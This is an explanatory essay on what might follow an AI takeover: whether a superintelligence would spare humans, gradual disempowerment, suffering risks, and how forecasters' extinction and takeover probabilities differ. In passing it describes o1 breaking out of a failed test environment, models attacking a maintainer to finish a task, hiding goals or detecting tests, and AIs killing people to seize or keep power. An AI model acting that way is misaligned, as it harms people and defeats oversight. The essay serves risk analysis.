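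Commenters objected that people today can't bind their descendants, who may not fear AI and may prefer to spend the planets on themselves. Matolcsi compared the promise to a child's vow to spend a hundred-millionth of any future fortune on action figures, which he thinks a rich adult might well honour. Another commenter pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations too, to reassure its younger self that killing people was safe. Matolcsi replied that it would have to outbid humans, some of whom would give up much more than one planet to save the Earth.

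Soares made two main objections in the same discussion. The first was that the simulations add nothing to the underlying trade. An AI that wants paperclips in the real universe should consider the total offered, and a million simulations offering ten planets each are worth no more to it than one offering ten million. The second was that an AI that cares only about its own experiences might regard the simulations as a threat and refuse to give in. Matolcsi accepted the first objection for an ideal reasoner, but he thinks the first AI to take over might reason more like people do and could be influenced by the number of simulations.

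Soares also doubted that enough branches would survive to pay. Someone who gives humanity a 50% chance may be unsure whether humans win in nearly all branches or almost none, so the estimate doesn't imply that they win in half. If humans in a doomed world would have needed 75 quantum coin tosses to go their way, survivors would be so rare that everything they owned couldn't buy the others a single star. At Ord's rate, about 36 tosses would already be too many for survivors to buy a month's delay.

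Greenblatt and Matolcsi answered this objection with the example of Soares's own career. Soares presumably thinks that his work reduces the chance of disaster by some worthwhile amount, say one part in ten billion, but his birth depended on tiny random events a few decades ago. If so few events can change the odds by that much, survivors can't be as rare as one branch in 2⁷⁵. Soares replied that how rare they are depends on how far back the branches divide. Over 50 years, 75 lucky coin tosses could easily produce different people and a different outcome. They would help much less if people could already hear the AI's factories approaching. But the earlier the branches divided, the less the survivors would have in common with us, and the more doomed civilizations they would have to rescue.

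Matolcsi and Soares then tried to settle the matter with a bet. Soares had claimed that simulators couldn't direct their rewards to the AIs that actually existed. While they were working out the terms, he conceded that simulators could do this well enough, and that AIs should take the offer if the simulations were convincing. He still thinks the plan amounts to a complicated sale to aliens, who could simply introduce themselves and buy the humans. He expects most buyers to act on their own whims rather than out of any obligation to us, and the resulting future to be weird rather than nice.

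Matolcsi doesn't think his plan would reliably save people either. An AI might ignore an argument about simulators it has never seen, or conclude that too many different simulators could exist for it to guess what they want. It might also use weapons of mass destruction to take over quickly, because a better chance of gaining control of the universe would matter more to it than the reward it would lose by killing people. His argument is mainly a reason to doubt that extinction is nearly certain after a takeover.

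### How slight concern could fail

An AI with slight concern for people could still kill them if it were impatient. All the estimates above measure the loss from a month's delay in galaxies, which makes sense only for an AI willing to wait millions or billions of years to use them. Greenblatt notes that slight concern might not be enough if the AI considered a month's delay a loss of more than about one part in a million. Even someone who discounts the future at just 3% a year would exceed that threshold, because they would treat a month's delay as a loss of about a quarter of 1%, some 150 million times as much as the lost galaxies. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would probably be less interested in taking over and more willing to make deals with people, because much of what they wanted would have lost its value by the time they won.

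Competition between AIs could also make it harder to spare humans, since an AI at war might be defeated if it paused even briefly. Each side might then kill people even if it would prefer to spare them, unless the sides could agree to slow down together.

An AI might also never get around to acting on such a small priority, as people and organisations often fail to do. A large company may be willing to spend a few pence on a favour for a stranger, but not do it because finding out what the stranger needs and assigning someone to the task would cost much more. Greenblatt thinks an AI in charge of a vast industrial project could handle such details better than people do, and considers it plausible but unlikely that such an AI would care slightly about humans and still neglect to save them.

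If an AI would lose almost nothing by sparing people, it would also lose almost nothing by killing them, so slight dislike could matter as much as slight concern. Christiano mentions AIs that "may just not like humans very much" among the likelier causes of extinction. Very slight concern would also do little to protect people during the takeover itself, when killing them might improve the AI's chance of winning.

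### What present AI models show

Tests of current models could at least show whether the concern an AI expresses for people also guides its actions. For example, a model might be given a hacking task that is easiest to complete by attacking the person who maintains a piece of software. The model might carry out the attack even though it says, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

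Such a result would be a good reason not to trust the model's statements about its values. If the model held back, that would not prove the statements trustworthy, because it might have detected the test.

An attack would reveal little, however, about whether an AI had slight concern for people. The model would have a task to finish, and the maintainer would be in the way. An AI that gave people a billionth of the weight in its decisions would attack in that situation, as would one that gave them none, so no test of this kind could distinguish between them. After a secure takeover, though, the AI would lose almost nothing by sparing people, and even a billionth of the weight might lead it to spare them.

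Cases in which a model gives up nothing by being kind are closer to that situation, and current models are usually considerate in ordinary conversation. But developers reward them for this, so the behaviour could come from real concern or from a habit of doing whatever earns approval. Only real concern would last in a superintelligence that no longer needed anyone's approval.

In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky describes a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The program had failed to start, so o1 looked around the system, found a misconfigured control interface, and started a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. Yudkowsky argues that training AI on ever harder problems will produce systems this persistent, and that they won't stop at a modest share of the Sun's energy. The test supports the first claim,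 but it isn't evidence about concern for people, since nobody stood to lose anything.

Further training could also remove whatever concern a model has now. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were intelligent enough to remake the world, and it has had little time to change it since, whereas developers keep training AI systems as the systems become more capable. Christiano found this the most persuasive reason to expect less kindness from AI than from humans, but he thinks it matters only if being kind disadvantages a system during training. Kindness would be a disadvantage in a hacking task like the imagined one if developers rewarded the model only for completing the task, because a version that attacks the maintainer would score higher than one that stops.

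## Alive without power: from comfortable survival to outcomes worse than death

If an AI spared people after a takeover, how they lived would depend on why it had spared them. An AI that wanted people to thrive could leave them the Earth and supply whatever they lacked. One that only wanted to study them could keep just a few in captivity. An AI with some other motive might treat people so badly that they would be better off dead.

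### What permanent disempowerment needs

The prediction of permanent disempowerment after a takeover depends on three premises: the AI keeps control, something gives it a reason to keep people alive, and people never regain control. The prediction of extinction also assumes AI control, but it assumes that the AI would not have a strong enough reason to spare anyone. It doesn't need the third premise, because people can't regain control if they are extinct.

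Yudkowsky and Soares reject the second premise. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they call survival scenarios niche and write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". They expect most scenarios in which people survive to be catastrophic too. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page of the supplement, answers the hope that AIs would protect humans as conservationists protect rare species. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the human wish to preserve nature as an accident of our psychology and expect an AI to have strange desires of its own instead. Christiano and Greenblatt, by contrast, think an AI might well have some weak motive to spare people.

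The third premise is easier to defend. Human dictatorships end when the ruler dies, the army changes sides or another country invades. A superintelligence wouldn't age or need human soldiers, and if it held the whole planet, there would be no other country to invade. DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, an introduction to risks of vast suffering, explains that it would also have a reason to keep its goals fixed. An AI judges every plan by its current goals, including a plan to change them. If it wants paperclips, it can foresee that it would make fewer of them if it came to want something else. An AI that doesn't want to hand back control today would therefore try to make sure that its successors don't want to either. Another AI might still overthrow it, but people would regain power only if the winner chose to give it to them.

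The survivors' numbers and their way of life depend on what the AI wants from them:

| What the AI wants | How many people it needs | How they might live |
|---|---|---|
| The people now alive get to live as they wish | Everyone | Comfortably, on a well-supplied Earth whose daily affairs they run |
| The human species continues | A few thousand | In a reserve, where the AI may decide who has children |
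| Knowledge about humans | A handful, or only records | As specimens |
| People stay in one particular condition | As many as it cares to keep or make | Well or terribly, depending on the condition |

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people could live comfortably without power. It claims that a superintelligence that keeps humanity alive can provide for people as well as the resources it sets aside for them allow. It also argues that people needn't feel coerced. Physics governs our bodies in every detail without overriding our will, and an AI could likewise manage the world around people while leaving their decisions to them.

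An AI that wanted human specimens could easily make them happy, but might not bother. It would at least have little to gain from exploiting them, because a superintelligence would have no use for human labour. Farmed animals, by contrast, suffer mainly because cramped conditions make meat cheaper.

### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people hand over their economic and political roles one at a time, because AI does each job better or more cheaply.

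"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the claim that institutions serve people mainly because they can't function without them, though votes and boycotts also help. Companies need workers, who then spend their wages on things people want. When the paper was written, consumer spending made up about 70% of the US economy, and payments for labour had stayed at around 60% of it for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a destructive ideology needs enough living believers to survive.

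AI could remove this dependence step by step. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officers risks losing to a faster enemy. Young people stop training for work that AI will soon do, which makes AI even more likely to do it. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues use, wages rise at first and then collapse before the last human tasks disappear. Governments come to depend on taxes on AI profits and, like some states that depend on oil, have less reason to listen to their citizens.

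Voters might respond by demanding that the state pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this would only move the problem from the economy to politics, because citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depended on their work or taxes.

This route shares only one step with the takeover argument, that companies will build very capable AI. It doesn't require the AI to have goals that conflict with ours, seek power, or win a struggle against people. Every system could do exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues rely instead on three premises: AI can replace people in nearly every role, anyone who holds back loses out to competitors, and people don't agree to stop in time. Since this route doesn't require a misaligned AI to seize power, a person can coherently think permanent disempowerment is more likely than an AI takeover. Better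 alignment of individual systems wouldn't be enough to prevent disempowerment by this route.

The result could be comfortable. In what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or state payments, but their part of the economy shrinks towards nothing. Almost all activity might eventually consist of vast computations that no human understands or wants. They compare human culture in such a world to Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence over the countries around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't reliably get food or shelter, even though the economy is enormous.

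The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the people in this story hardly react. The feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe all make matters worse, but real societies also resist. People act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. For example, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can make customers withdraw so much money that it does fail. Similarly, fear of AI could cause political conflict long before AI had taken most jobs.

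Jedlička gives a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as the natural result of present trends, but he doesn't show that the people who resist would win. Strikes and mutinies work because employers and governments need people, so resistance would have to come while employers and governments still need them. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it early. Expectations can also speed up disempowerment, as when people give up on skills they think AI is about to replace.

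### Whether powerless people would survive

Some people doubt that disempowerment is a stable outcome. They think that humans who have no power and produce nothing useful will soon die, and that every prediction of disempowerment is therefore a prediction of delayed extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues partly agree. They warn that people who control no resources may be unable to keep themselves alive, and that this could plausibly lead to extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs and then cannot afford what they need to survive.

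This could happen through competition for land, without anyone wishing people harm. A hectare of good wheat yields about 8 tonnes of grain a year, an average of about 3.5 kilowatts of food energy, which is enough for 30 people. Solar panels on the same hectare might average 100 kilowatts of electricity. If AI companies would buy all the electricity they could get, and people without wages could pay little for bread, landowners would make far more money from panels. Entertainment might still be almost free, because it needs so little land.

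Laws could protect the farms only if somebody enforced them. If people survive only because they own property or have legal rights, they depend on courts and police that no longer need them. The objection is strong in that case, but much weaker if a single AI controls the world and wants people to live, because they then don't need anything to bargain with.

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by almost 90% between about 1915 and 1960, as tractors and cars took over their work. Horses survived because many people like them. By analogy, a takeover by one AI that cares slightly about people could be safer for humans than gradual disempowerment, in which many AIs compete and nobody has decided to keep humans alive.

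Even then, the AI would have to keep wanting this for a very long time. If there were a 1% chance each century that the arrangement ended, either because the AI stopped sparing people or because people regained control, it would probably end within 7,000 years. Anyone who predicts *permanent* disempowerment has to believe that the chance is far smaller, or that it shrinks quickly as the AI becomes more secure. The AI has reasons to keep its goals fixed, which supports that belief, but only if concern for people is one of those goals. If it spares people because it hopes to sell them to aliens, it loses that reason once it gives up on finding a buyer.

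### Whether an AI-run future could be good

Others accept that humanity could survive without control but doubt that this would be so bad. Carlsmith discussed several reasons why permanent, unintended disempowerment might not be an existential catastrophe, though he gave a 95% probability that it would be.

According to one of them, all sufficiently intelligent minds come to see what is right and act on it. Carlsmith isn't persuaded, because an AI built to lose at chess would only get better at losing as it became more intelligent. It wouldn't discover that it ought to win. He finds it harder to judge whether intelligent agents tend to become cooperative because cooperation benefits them. But intelligent people have committed many atrocities, and he thinks it unwise to rely on this kind of reasoning to restrain an AI much more powerful than we are. The AIs might also be conscious and happy,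 or share some human values, in which case their future could be quite valuable even if humans had no say in it.

AI Frontiers' September 2026 commentary *Suicidal Compassion* warns that some utilitarians at AI companies, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs. But people can value artificial minds and still fear a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares oppose building superintelligence, though not because they think only humans matter. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, they write that they would feel betrayed if people created machines that could think and feel, and then enslaved them. Soares, who accepts the fragility of value, expects a misaligned AI to make a future with little value of any kind.

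A future that is good for AIs could be terrible for people, even if a utilitarian judged that a billion galaxies of happy machines outweighed the misery of eight billion humans. Carlsmith thinks it may ultimately be right to share power with AIs, some of which might have a just claim to political rights. He wants people to choose this deliberately and with understanding. If they lose control by accident, they can't first check whether the AI's values are good.

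### Why indifference doesn't lead to torment

An AI that did not care about people would have no reason to make them suffer. It would be more likely to kill them as a side effect, as Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking. Keeping someone alive in misery takes food, shelter and supervision, and an indifferent AI would use those resources for something else. So a fate worse than death requires an AI that wants something involving minds. It might want people to be in a certain state, or it might use minds as tools without caring how they feel.

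Researchers call the danger of a suffering catastrophe a *suffering risk*, or *s-risk*. DiGiovanni uses Tobias Baumann's classification, which divides these risks by cause. Suffering is incidental if it is a side effect of an agent pursuing something else, and agential if someone causes it on purpose. Baumann's third category, natural suffering, covers suffering that no agent causes, such as that of wild animals on other planets. This category doesn't depend on AI.

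Such suffering could exist in a future that is good overall. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, so humanity's potential is almost intact and there has been no existential catastrophe. But there are more than a million billion unhappy beings for every person alive today.

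### Threats, near misses and malice

Threats are one possible cause of deliberately inflicted suffering. If one AI cared about people and a rival didn't, the rival could threaten to torture people or simulated minds unless the first AI gave up some territory. Althaus and Gloor point out that this sort of extortion works when only one side is compassionate.

Nobody suffers if the victim of the extortion gives in. But suppose the rival would gain four stars if its threat worked, and would use up one star's worth of resources carrying it out if it failed. The rival would gain, on average, if more than one in five such threats worked, even if it had to carry out most of them. An AI that never gave in to threats, and could prove it, would give its rivals no reason to make them.

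Both sides would be better off with a deal, and DiGiovanni notes that each would have an incentive to avoid carrying out threats. But countries also have good reasons to avoid war, and they still fight when they misjudge each other or can't trust each other to keep an agreement. DiGiovanni expects the same problems between AIs. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, adds that an AI might carry out a threat because another agent paid it to.

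A mistake in the goals of an AI designed to care about people could also lead it to harm them. On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik calls this a *near miss*, in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI human values. In his simplest example, the AI has a perfect description of everything people value, but an error reverses its sign. The AI then makes the world as bad as possible by human standards, which it couldn't do if it had never learned what people value.

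Small errors sometimes produce the opposite of what people intend. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, an aide asked whether a suspicious email to John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, was real. A colleague who meant to type "illegitimate" replied that it was "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. OpenAI once meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug trained it to produce as much of that text as possible.

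In Tomasik's second, less extreme example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but its definition of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it creates suffer from something like severe depression. These minds would suffer much less than the victims of a reversed AI, because their suffering would be a side effect, but there could be an astronomical number of them.

Tomasik uses a calculation to show why a tiny chance of a reversal might matter. Suppose the future would normally contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that correctly wanted to prevent suffering could remove at most that millionth, whereas one with that goal reversed would create nearly the full amount. A one-in-a-million chance of a reversal would therefore cancel out the benefit. In this respect, partly successful alignment could be more dangerous than none. The risk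 of a near miss is close to zero if developers don't try to give an AI human values, rises as they get closer to succeeding, and falls to zero if they succeed completely.

He doesn't conclude that alignment research is harmful. He calls the calculation simplistic and hopes that a literal reversal is unrealistic, since developers could check for it. They would easily notice a reversed model if it gave terrible answers from the start, though a very capable one might hide its goals. He also isn't sure that near misses would cause more suffering than AIs with alien goals. An AI that nearly shared our values might at least avoid the worst kinds of agony, while one whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to avoid simulating creatures in pain if that was useful.

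An AI might also end up wanting people to be in one particular state, because people feature heavily in its training. In Greenblatt's example, an AI rewires people's brains so that they approve of it. Those people might not be in pain, but many of us would rather die than live like that. An AI could even want to hurt people. DiGiovanni suggests that training might favour spiteful or vengeful AIs for reasons similar to those that led evolution to favour such traits in people, or that AIs might copy these traits from human writing.

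The best-known example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Kulveit and colleagues report that after conversations and news stories about Sydney had spread widely online, a few lines of prompting could produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. A hostile character can therefore spread through training data, but the actual harm was small, and the episode doesn't show that any of these models had a lasting goal of harming people.

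Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to keep a strong interest in the condition of the particular people alive today, because after reflection it would probably prefer a more general goal. If AIs take over, he estimates an 8% chance that they kill many people because they actively want to, including a 4% chance that this causes extinction. Those figures include drastic alterations that he counts as death. He gives no separate estimate for fates worse than death.

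### Suffering in AI workers and simulations

An AI could cause vast suffering without wanting anyone to suffer if it used minds as tools. Althaus and Gloor mention fleets of robot workers, and supercomputers that simulate the Earth's past for scientific research. If the workers or the simulated creatures could feel, an AI with no concern for their suffering would accept any amount of it for the slightest advantage.

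Slavery and factory farming are the obvious precedents. DiGiovanni notes that farmers killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, up from at least 10 billion in 1970, and most people who eat the meat don't want the animals to suffer. A superintelligence might find it hard to do without simulations. To predict how an alien civilization would behave, for example, it might simulate the evolution of life on that civilization's planet in great detail. More detail would improve the prediction, but might also create generations of animals that really felt hunger, disease and fear.

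This is the only proposed cause that doesn't require anyone to care about people or their values. It also doesn't require any people to be alive, so an AI could kill every human and then fill the galaxy with suffering machines. But the argument depends on computer programs being able to suffer, which is controversial. Even if they can, nobody knows whether a superintelligence would find it easy to build workers that don't. A worker might need some signal that it has been damaged, but it isn't clear that the signal has to hurt. DiGiovanni thinks this kind of suffering is unlikely if painless minds are very easy to design. If designing them takes some effort, an indifferent AI might not bother.

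Alignment wouldn't necessarily prevent the problem. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* warns that an AI could faithfully adopt present human values and then spread factory farming, or wild animals with their diseases and predators, on a much larger scale. The people in that future could be safe and content while the animals suffered.

### How likely suffering on this scale is

Althaus and Gloor argue that even if each of these causes is improbable, it may be fairly likely that at least one of them occurs. If ten independent causes each had a 1% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be nearly 10%. They also point to evolution, an indifferent process that produced an immense amount of animal suffering.

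The combined figure is only as reliable as the individual estimates. If each of the ten causes had a one-in-a-million chance, the total would be one in 100,000. A long list can therefore make a risk look larger without any evidence about the items on it. The argument also applies equally to happiness, because an AI's workers or simulated creatures might enjoy their lives. Althaus and Gloor acknowledge this, but reply that there are probably fewer ways to arrange matter into something people would value highly than into something that suffers badly.

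Researchers disagree about how likely suffering risks are. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) describes them as comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. DiGiovanni, writing later for the same research group, says the worst of them seem much less likely than extinction. DiGiovanni also reports two general reasons for doubt: nobody has direct evidence of such a catastrophe, and most intelligent agents would want to use the future for something other than suffering. The second reason is convincing against deliberate cruelty but weaker against suffering as a side effect.

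The case for taking outcomes worse than death seriously rests more on how bad they would be than on how likely they are. Someone who thinks preventing misery matters much more than creating happiness may prioritize a very small risk of them. Others may reasonably focus on extinction or takeover, for which there is more evidence.

### How concern for people could save or harm them

People survive a takeover only if the AI, or somebody who can influence it, has an interest in them. Most of the ways people now alive could suffer a fate worse than death also require such an interest. A threat to hurt people works because someone cares about them, and a near miss happens when developers almost succeed in teaching an AI to care about people. If an AI kept people to sell to aliens, what happened to them would depend on what the buyers wanted them for.

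Making AIs more interested in people could therefore reduce the risk of extinction while increasing the risk of something worse. Suppose that after a takeover, the AI has a 50% chance of having no interest in people and killing them all. If it is interested in them, its interest has a 2% chance of taking a horrible form. The overall chance of a fate worse than death is then 1%. If better training cut the chance of indifference to 10%, extinction would become five times less likely, but the chance of a fate worse than death would rise to 1.8%. These numbers are invented, and better training might also make the horrible forms rarer.

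Even a superintelligence with only a slight interest in humans could do great harm. A billionth of the stars within its reach would still be a trillion stars, more than enough to keep everyone alive in luxury or to make a vast number of minds suffer.

The outcome depends mostly on whether the AI cares about what people themselves want. An AI with the kind of concern Christiano described to Soares would have a reason to stop if people objected to how it treated them. An AI that wanted people in one particular condition might instead alter them so that they no longer objected.

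## How one person's estimate changes with the outcome named

An AI that takes over might kill everyone, keep a few people in captivity or leave most people alive. A forecaster who thinks all of these are possible needs a separate probability for each. If every case of one outcome is also a case of another, the first can't be more probable than the second. For example, everyone dying is one way for most people to die, so a forecaster who gives a 30% chance that everyone dies must, to be consistent, give at least a 30% chance that most people die.

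An estimate of the probability that any one of several outcomes will happen gives only an upper limit for each outcome. Suppose Clara gives a 30% probability of "extinction or permanent disempowerment". She might mean 28% for extinction and 2% for disempowerment, or the reverse.

Similarly, the expected share of people killed is at least as high as the probability of extinction, because extinction kills everyone. It can be much higher, as when a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 50% chance that half of humanity dies give an expected share of 26%.

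### Christiano's figures from 2023

In a 2023 interview with the podcast Bankless, Christiano said the chance of "doom" shortly after AI reached human level might be 50-50 (Fortune, 2023). He also put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10 to 20%. After seeing people misinterpret figures he had quoted on a podcast, he published a fuller list, in which "powerful AI" meant AI able to make human labour obsolete.

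| Outcome | Probability | How it divides |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from systems that people build, 7% from smarter systems that those AIs build later |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from a takeover, 9% from mass death without one, 15% in other ways |

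A journalist looking for Christiano's p(doom) could have chosen 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% from this list. Even a reader who knew his work had assumed his figure for a spoiled future was closer to 20% than 50%. The reader's own figure was 80 to 90%, so the two disagreed much less than the reader had thought.

None of the numbers is a probability of extinction. Christiano said that "most" meant more than half of humanity, so the 20% includes cases in which billions survive. By the rule above, his probability of extinction within those ten years was at most 20%, including at most 11% from a takeover. When he added up the 46%, he counted all of the 9% for mass death without a takeover as extinction, which he later admitted was imprecise.

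The figures for takeover and mass death overlap, because both include the 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people. The chance that at least one of the two happens is therefore 22% + 20% − 11%, or 31%. The remaining 15 points of the 46% come from futures in which neither happens, for instance because people somehow go crazy once they have powerful AI.

The list also suggests that about half of takeovers would kill most people, since Christiano gives a 22% chance of takeover and an 11% chance that one kills most people. One reader objected that the ten-year limit applied to the deaths but not to the takeovers, so the true share might be higher. Christiano replied that nearly all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough for the distinction to matter.

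His estimates also depended on what people did about the danger. He based the 22% on realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. If people made no effort, he thought the chance would be about 50%, rising to perhaps 80 or 90% if that continued indefinitely. He doubted, though, that "no effort" had a clear meaning. He warned readers to treat every figure as having half a significant digit, because he might say 33% one day, 50% the next and 66% the day after.

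### The same problem in November 2026

Christiano gave new figures in November 2026, in three public lectures in Toronto and an interview with Patel. Two months earlier, he had put the risk of losing control within the next year at 4%. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told Patel the one-year risk of a takeover looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

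His estimate had probably risen, since he pointed to hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems in about a month. But his wording doesn't show by how much. A forecaster whose estimate was still 4% could say the same thing, because 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% by ratio (10% is two and a half times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%).

In the lectures, Christiano also mentioned a figure of about 20% for the same period. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes the full sentence, which gives the figure for AI preventing people from living normally "because you are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage". This outcome is broader than takeover and would include, for example, a failed takeover that wrecked the power grid, so the 20% is consistent with 10% for takeover. Wilkins's headline leaves out the collateral damage, so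 readers could easily conclude that Christiano gives a 20% chance of death or slavery.

Christiano also said the chance of a takeover would be like a coin flip if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. The sentence Wilkins quotes has no deadline, but Wilkins applies it to "the next year or so". EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives three years and makes the estimate conditional on AI companies failing to take proactive steps.

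In his most widely reported remark, Christiano told his audience that for most people in the room, the most likely reason they would die was an AI accident (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). The most likely cause of death can still have a probability well below 50%. Cancer now causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada. If AI accidents killed 20% of the audience and the other causes kept their present proportions, cancer would kill a quarter of the remaining 80%, which is also 20%. Any chance above 20% would therefore make an AI accident the most likely cause.

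*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives Christiano's definition of a takeover: a world in which AI systems "call the shots" and people are as unable to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military. Christiano then added, separately, that it was "reasonably likely many people would die" during the transition or soon after. The same article's subheading, "AI will probably kill most of us", drops the condition that a takeover happens and changes "many" to "most".

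### Greenblatt's calculation

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over and estimates how many people die. He gives a chance of about 25% that everyone dies, and puts expected deaths at about 50% of people. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he shows most of his steps.

He begins with industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it. He gives an 85% chance that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, for example because the AIs are impatient or competing with each other. So the chance that the motive exists and is enough is 85% × 80%, or about 70%.

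Two adjustments raise this a little. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care much more about people and devote over a thousandth of their resources to them, which would usually overcome the obstacles. That cuts the 20% to about 15%. The AIs might also not want to expand rapidly at all. He ends up with about a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

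He then estimates two other causes of death:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; expected deaths of about 30% |
| AIs actively want to kill people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| Killing people to take or keep power | 5%, if industry hasn't caused extinction | Expected deaths of about 25%, on the same condition |

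The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. If the causes are independent, the chance of surviving all three is 85% × 96% × 95%, or 77.5%, so the chance of extinction is 22.5%. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs.

He puts the chance that everyone dies at 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he thinks about 35% of people die on average, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about 50% of people. The 35% is consistent with his other figures, which imply that, leaving out extinction, industry kills about 16% of people on average and the struggle for power kills about 21% of the rest.

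The result depends mostly on the first step, the chance that AIs would care about people even a little. Greenblatt puts this at 85%, while the commenter who proposed the points system puts it at no more than 10 to 15%. If AIs with no motive to spare people would kill everyone, as Greenblatt believes, the commenter's figure implies at least an 85% chance of extinction after a takeover. The two could agree about everything else, including how little it would take to keep people alive, and their estimates of the chance of extinction would still differ by a factor of more than three.

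### Levin's reply: nearly everyone or hardly anyone

The researcher John Clark Levin replied to Greenblatt in 2026. He expects AI to kill either very few people or almost all of them, and he gives four reasons:

- People would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil. They would either stop the AI in time or become a threat that it had to eliminate.
- Defences tend to hold until they fail completely. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of room, and an army can protect civilians from a massacre until it loses.
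- Killing about half of humanity would require a very particular mix of ability and intent. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.
- A rogue AI may not be rational. Present models often defy people after lapsing into a delusional or malicious character, and an AI in that state might kill people even at great cost to itself.

The first reason is weakest if the AI has already taken over. If it controls the armies before its industry begins to heat the planet, people have little left to fight with, so the AI has little need to exterminate them. Levin himself calls the airliner comparison loose. His last reason is a better challenge to Greenblatt, because the small motives Greenblatt relies on protect people only if the AI acts on them sensibly.

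Levin's estimates cover all futures, including those without a takeover:

- 29% for extinction, or for the survival of a tiny fraction of humanity in zoo-like conditions;
- 8% for superintelligence killing more than 1% but fewer than 99% of people;
- 63% for it killing fewer than 1%.

The first class combines extinction and severe disempowerment, two of the outcomes that are most important to distinguish in this subject. People in a zoo are severely disempowered, but humanity is not extinct by Greenblatt's definition. Levin's probability of extinction could therefore be anything up to 29%. A disease that killed 99.9% of people and left the survivors free would also fit none of the classes.

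He adds that his figures imply expected deaths of about 89% of humanity if there is a takeover, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. The arithmetic works if the first two classes, which total 37%, contain only takeovers and the third contains none. If AI kills half of humanity on average in the second class, expected deaths are (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89%. This calculation excludes takeovers that kill almost nobody. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 points in the third class, expected deaths after a takeover would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or 70%.

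Some of the gap between Levin's and Greenblatt's estimates may come from what they count as a takeover, and the rest from what they expect an AI to do. The possibility that an AI keeps a few thousand people alive in a zoo affects estimates of extinction much more than estimates of the share of humanity that dies, because so few survivors hardly change that share.

### From takeover to extinction: a worked example

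Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, estimated in 2026 that the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years was about 35%. He mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow a takeover. Multiplying his figure by Greenblatt's gives a chance of extinction that neither man stated. The last column of the table also uses Shlegeris's 35%, but with an assumed 90% chance that a takeover ends in extinction, which is closer to what Soares and Yudkowsky expect.

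| | Greenblatt's figures after a takeover | 90% chance of extinction after a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover within ten years | 35% | 35% |
| Takeover within ten years, then extinction | 9% | 32% |
| Expected deaths from such a takeover | 17.5% | At least 32% |

A person with the first set of beliefs could truthfully report 35%, 17.5% or 9%, depending on which outcome the question named. Someone who heard only the 35% couldn't tell which set of beliefs the speaker held.

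Shlegeris's ten-year deadline applies to the takeover, but Greenblatt allows another 300 years for extinction, so the 9% is not the chance of extinction within ten years. Greenblatt has said he imagines most of the deaths happening within a few years of a takeover, but full extinction could take considerably longer. The 17.5% is therefore closer than the 9% to a forecast about people now alive.

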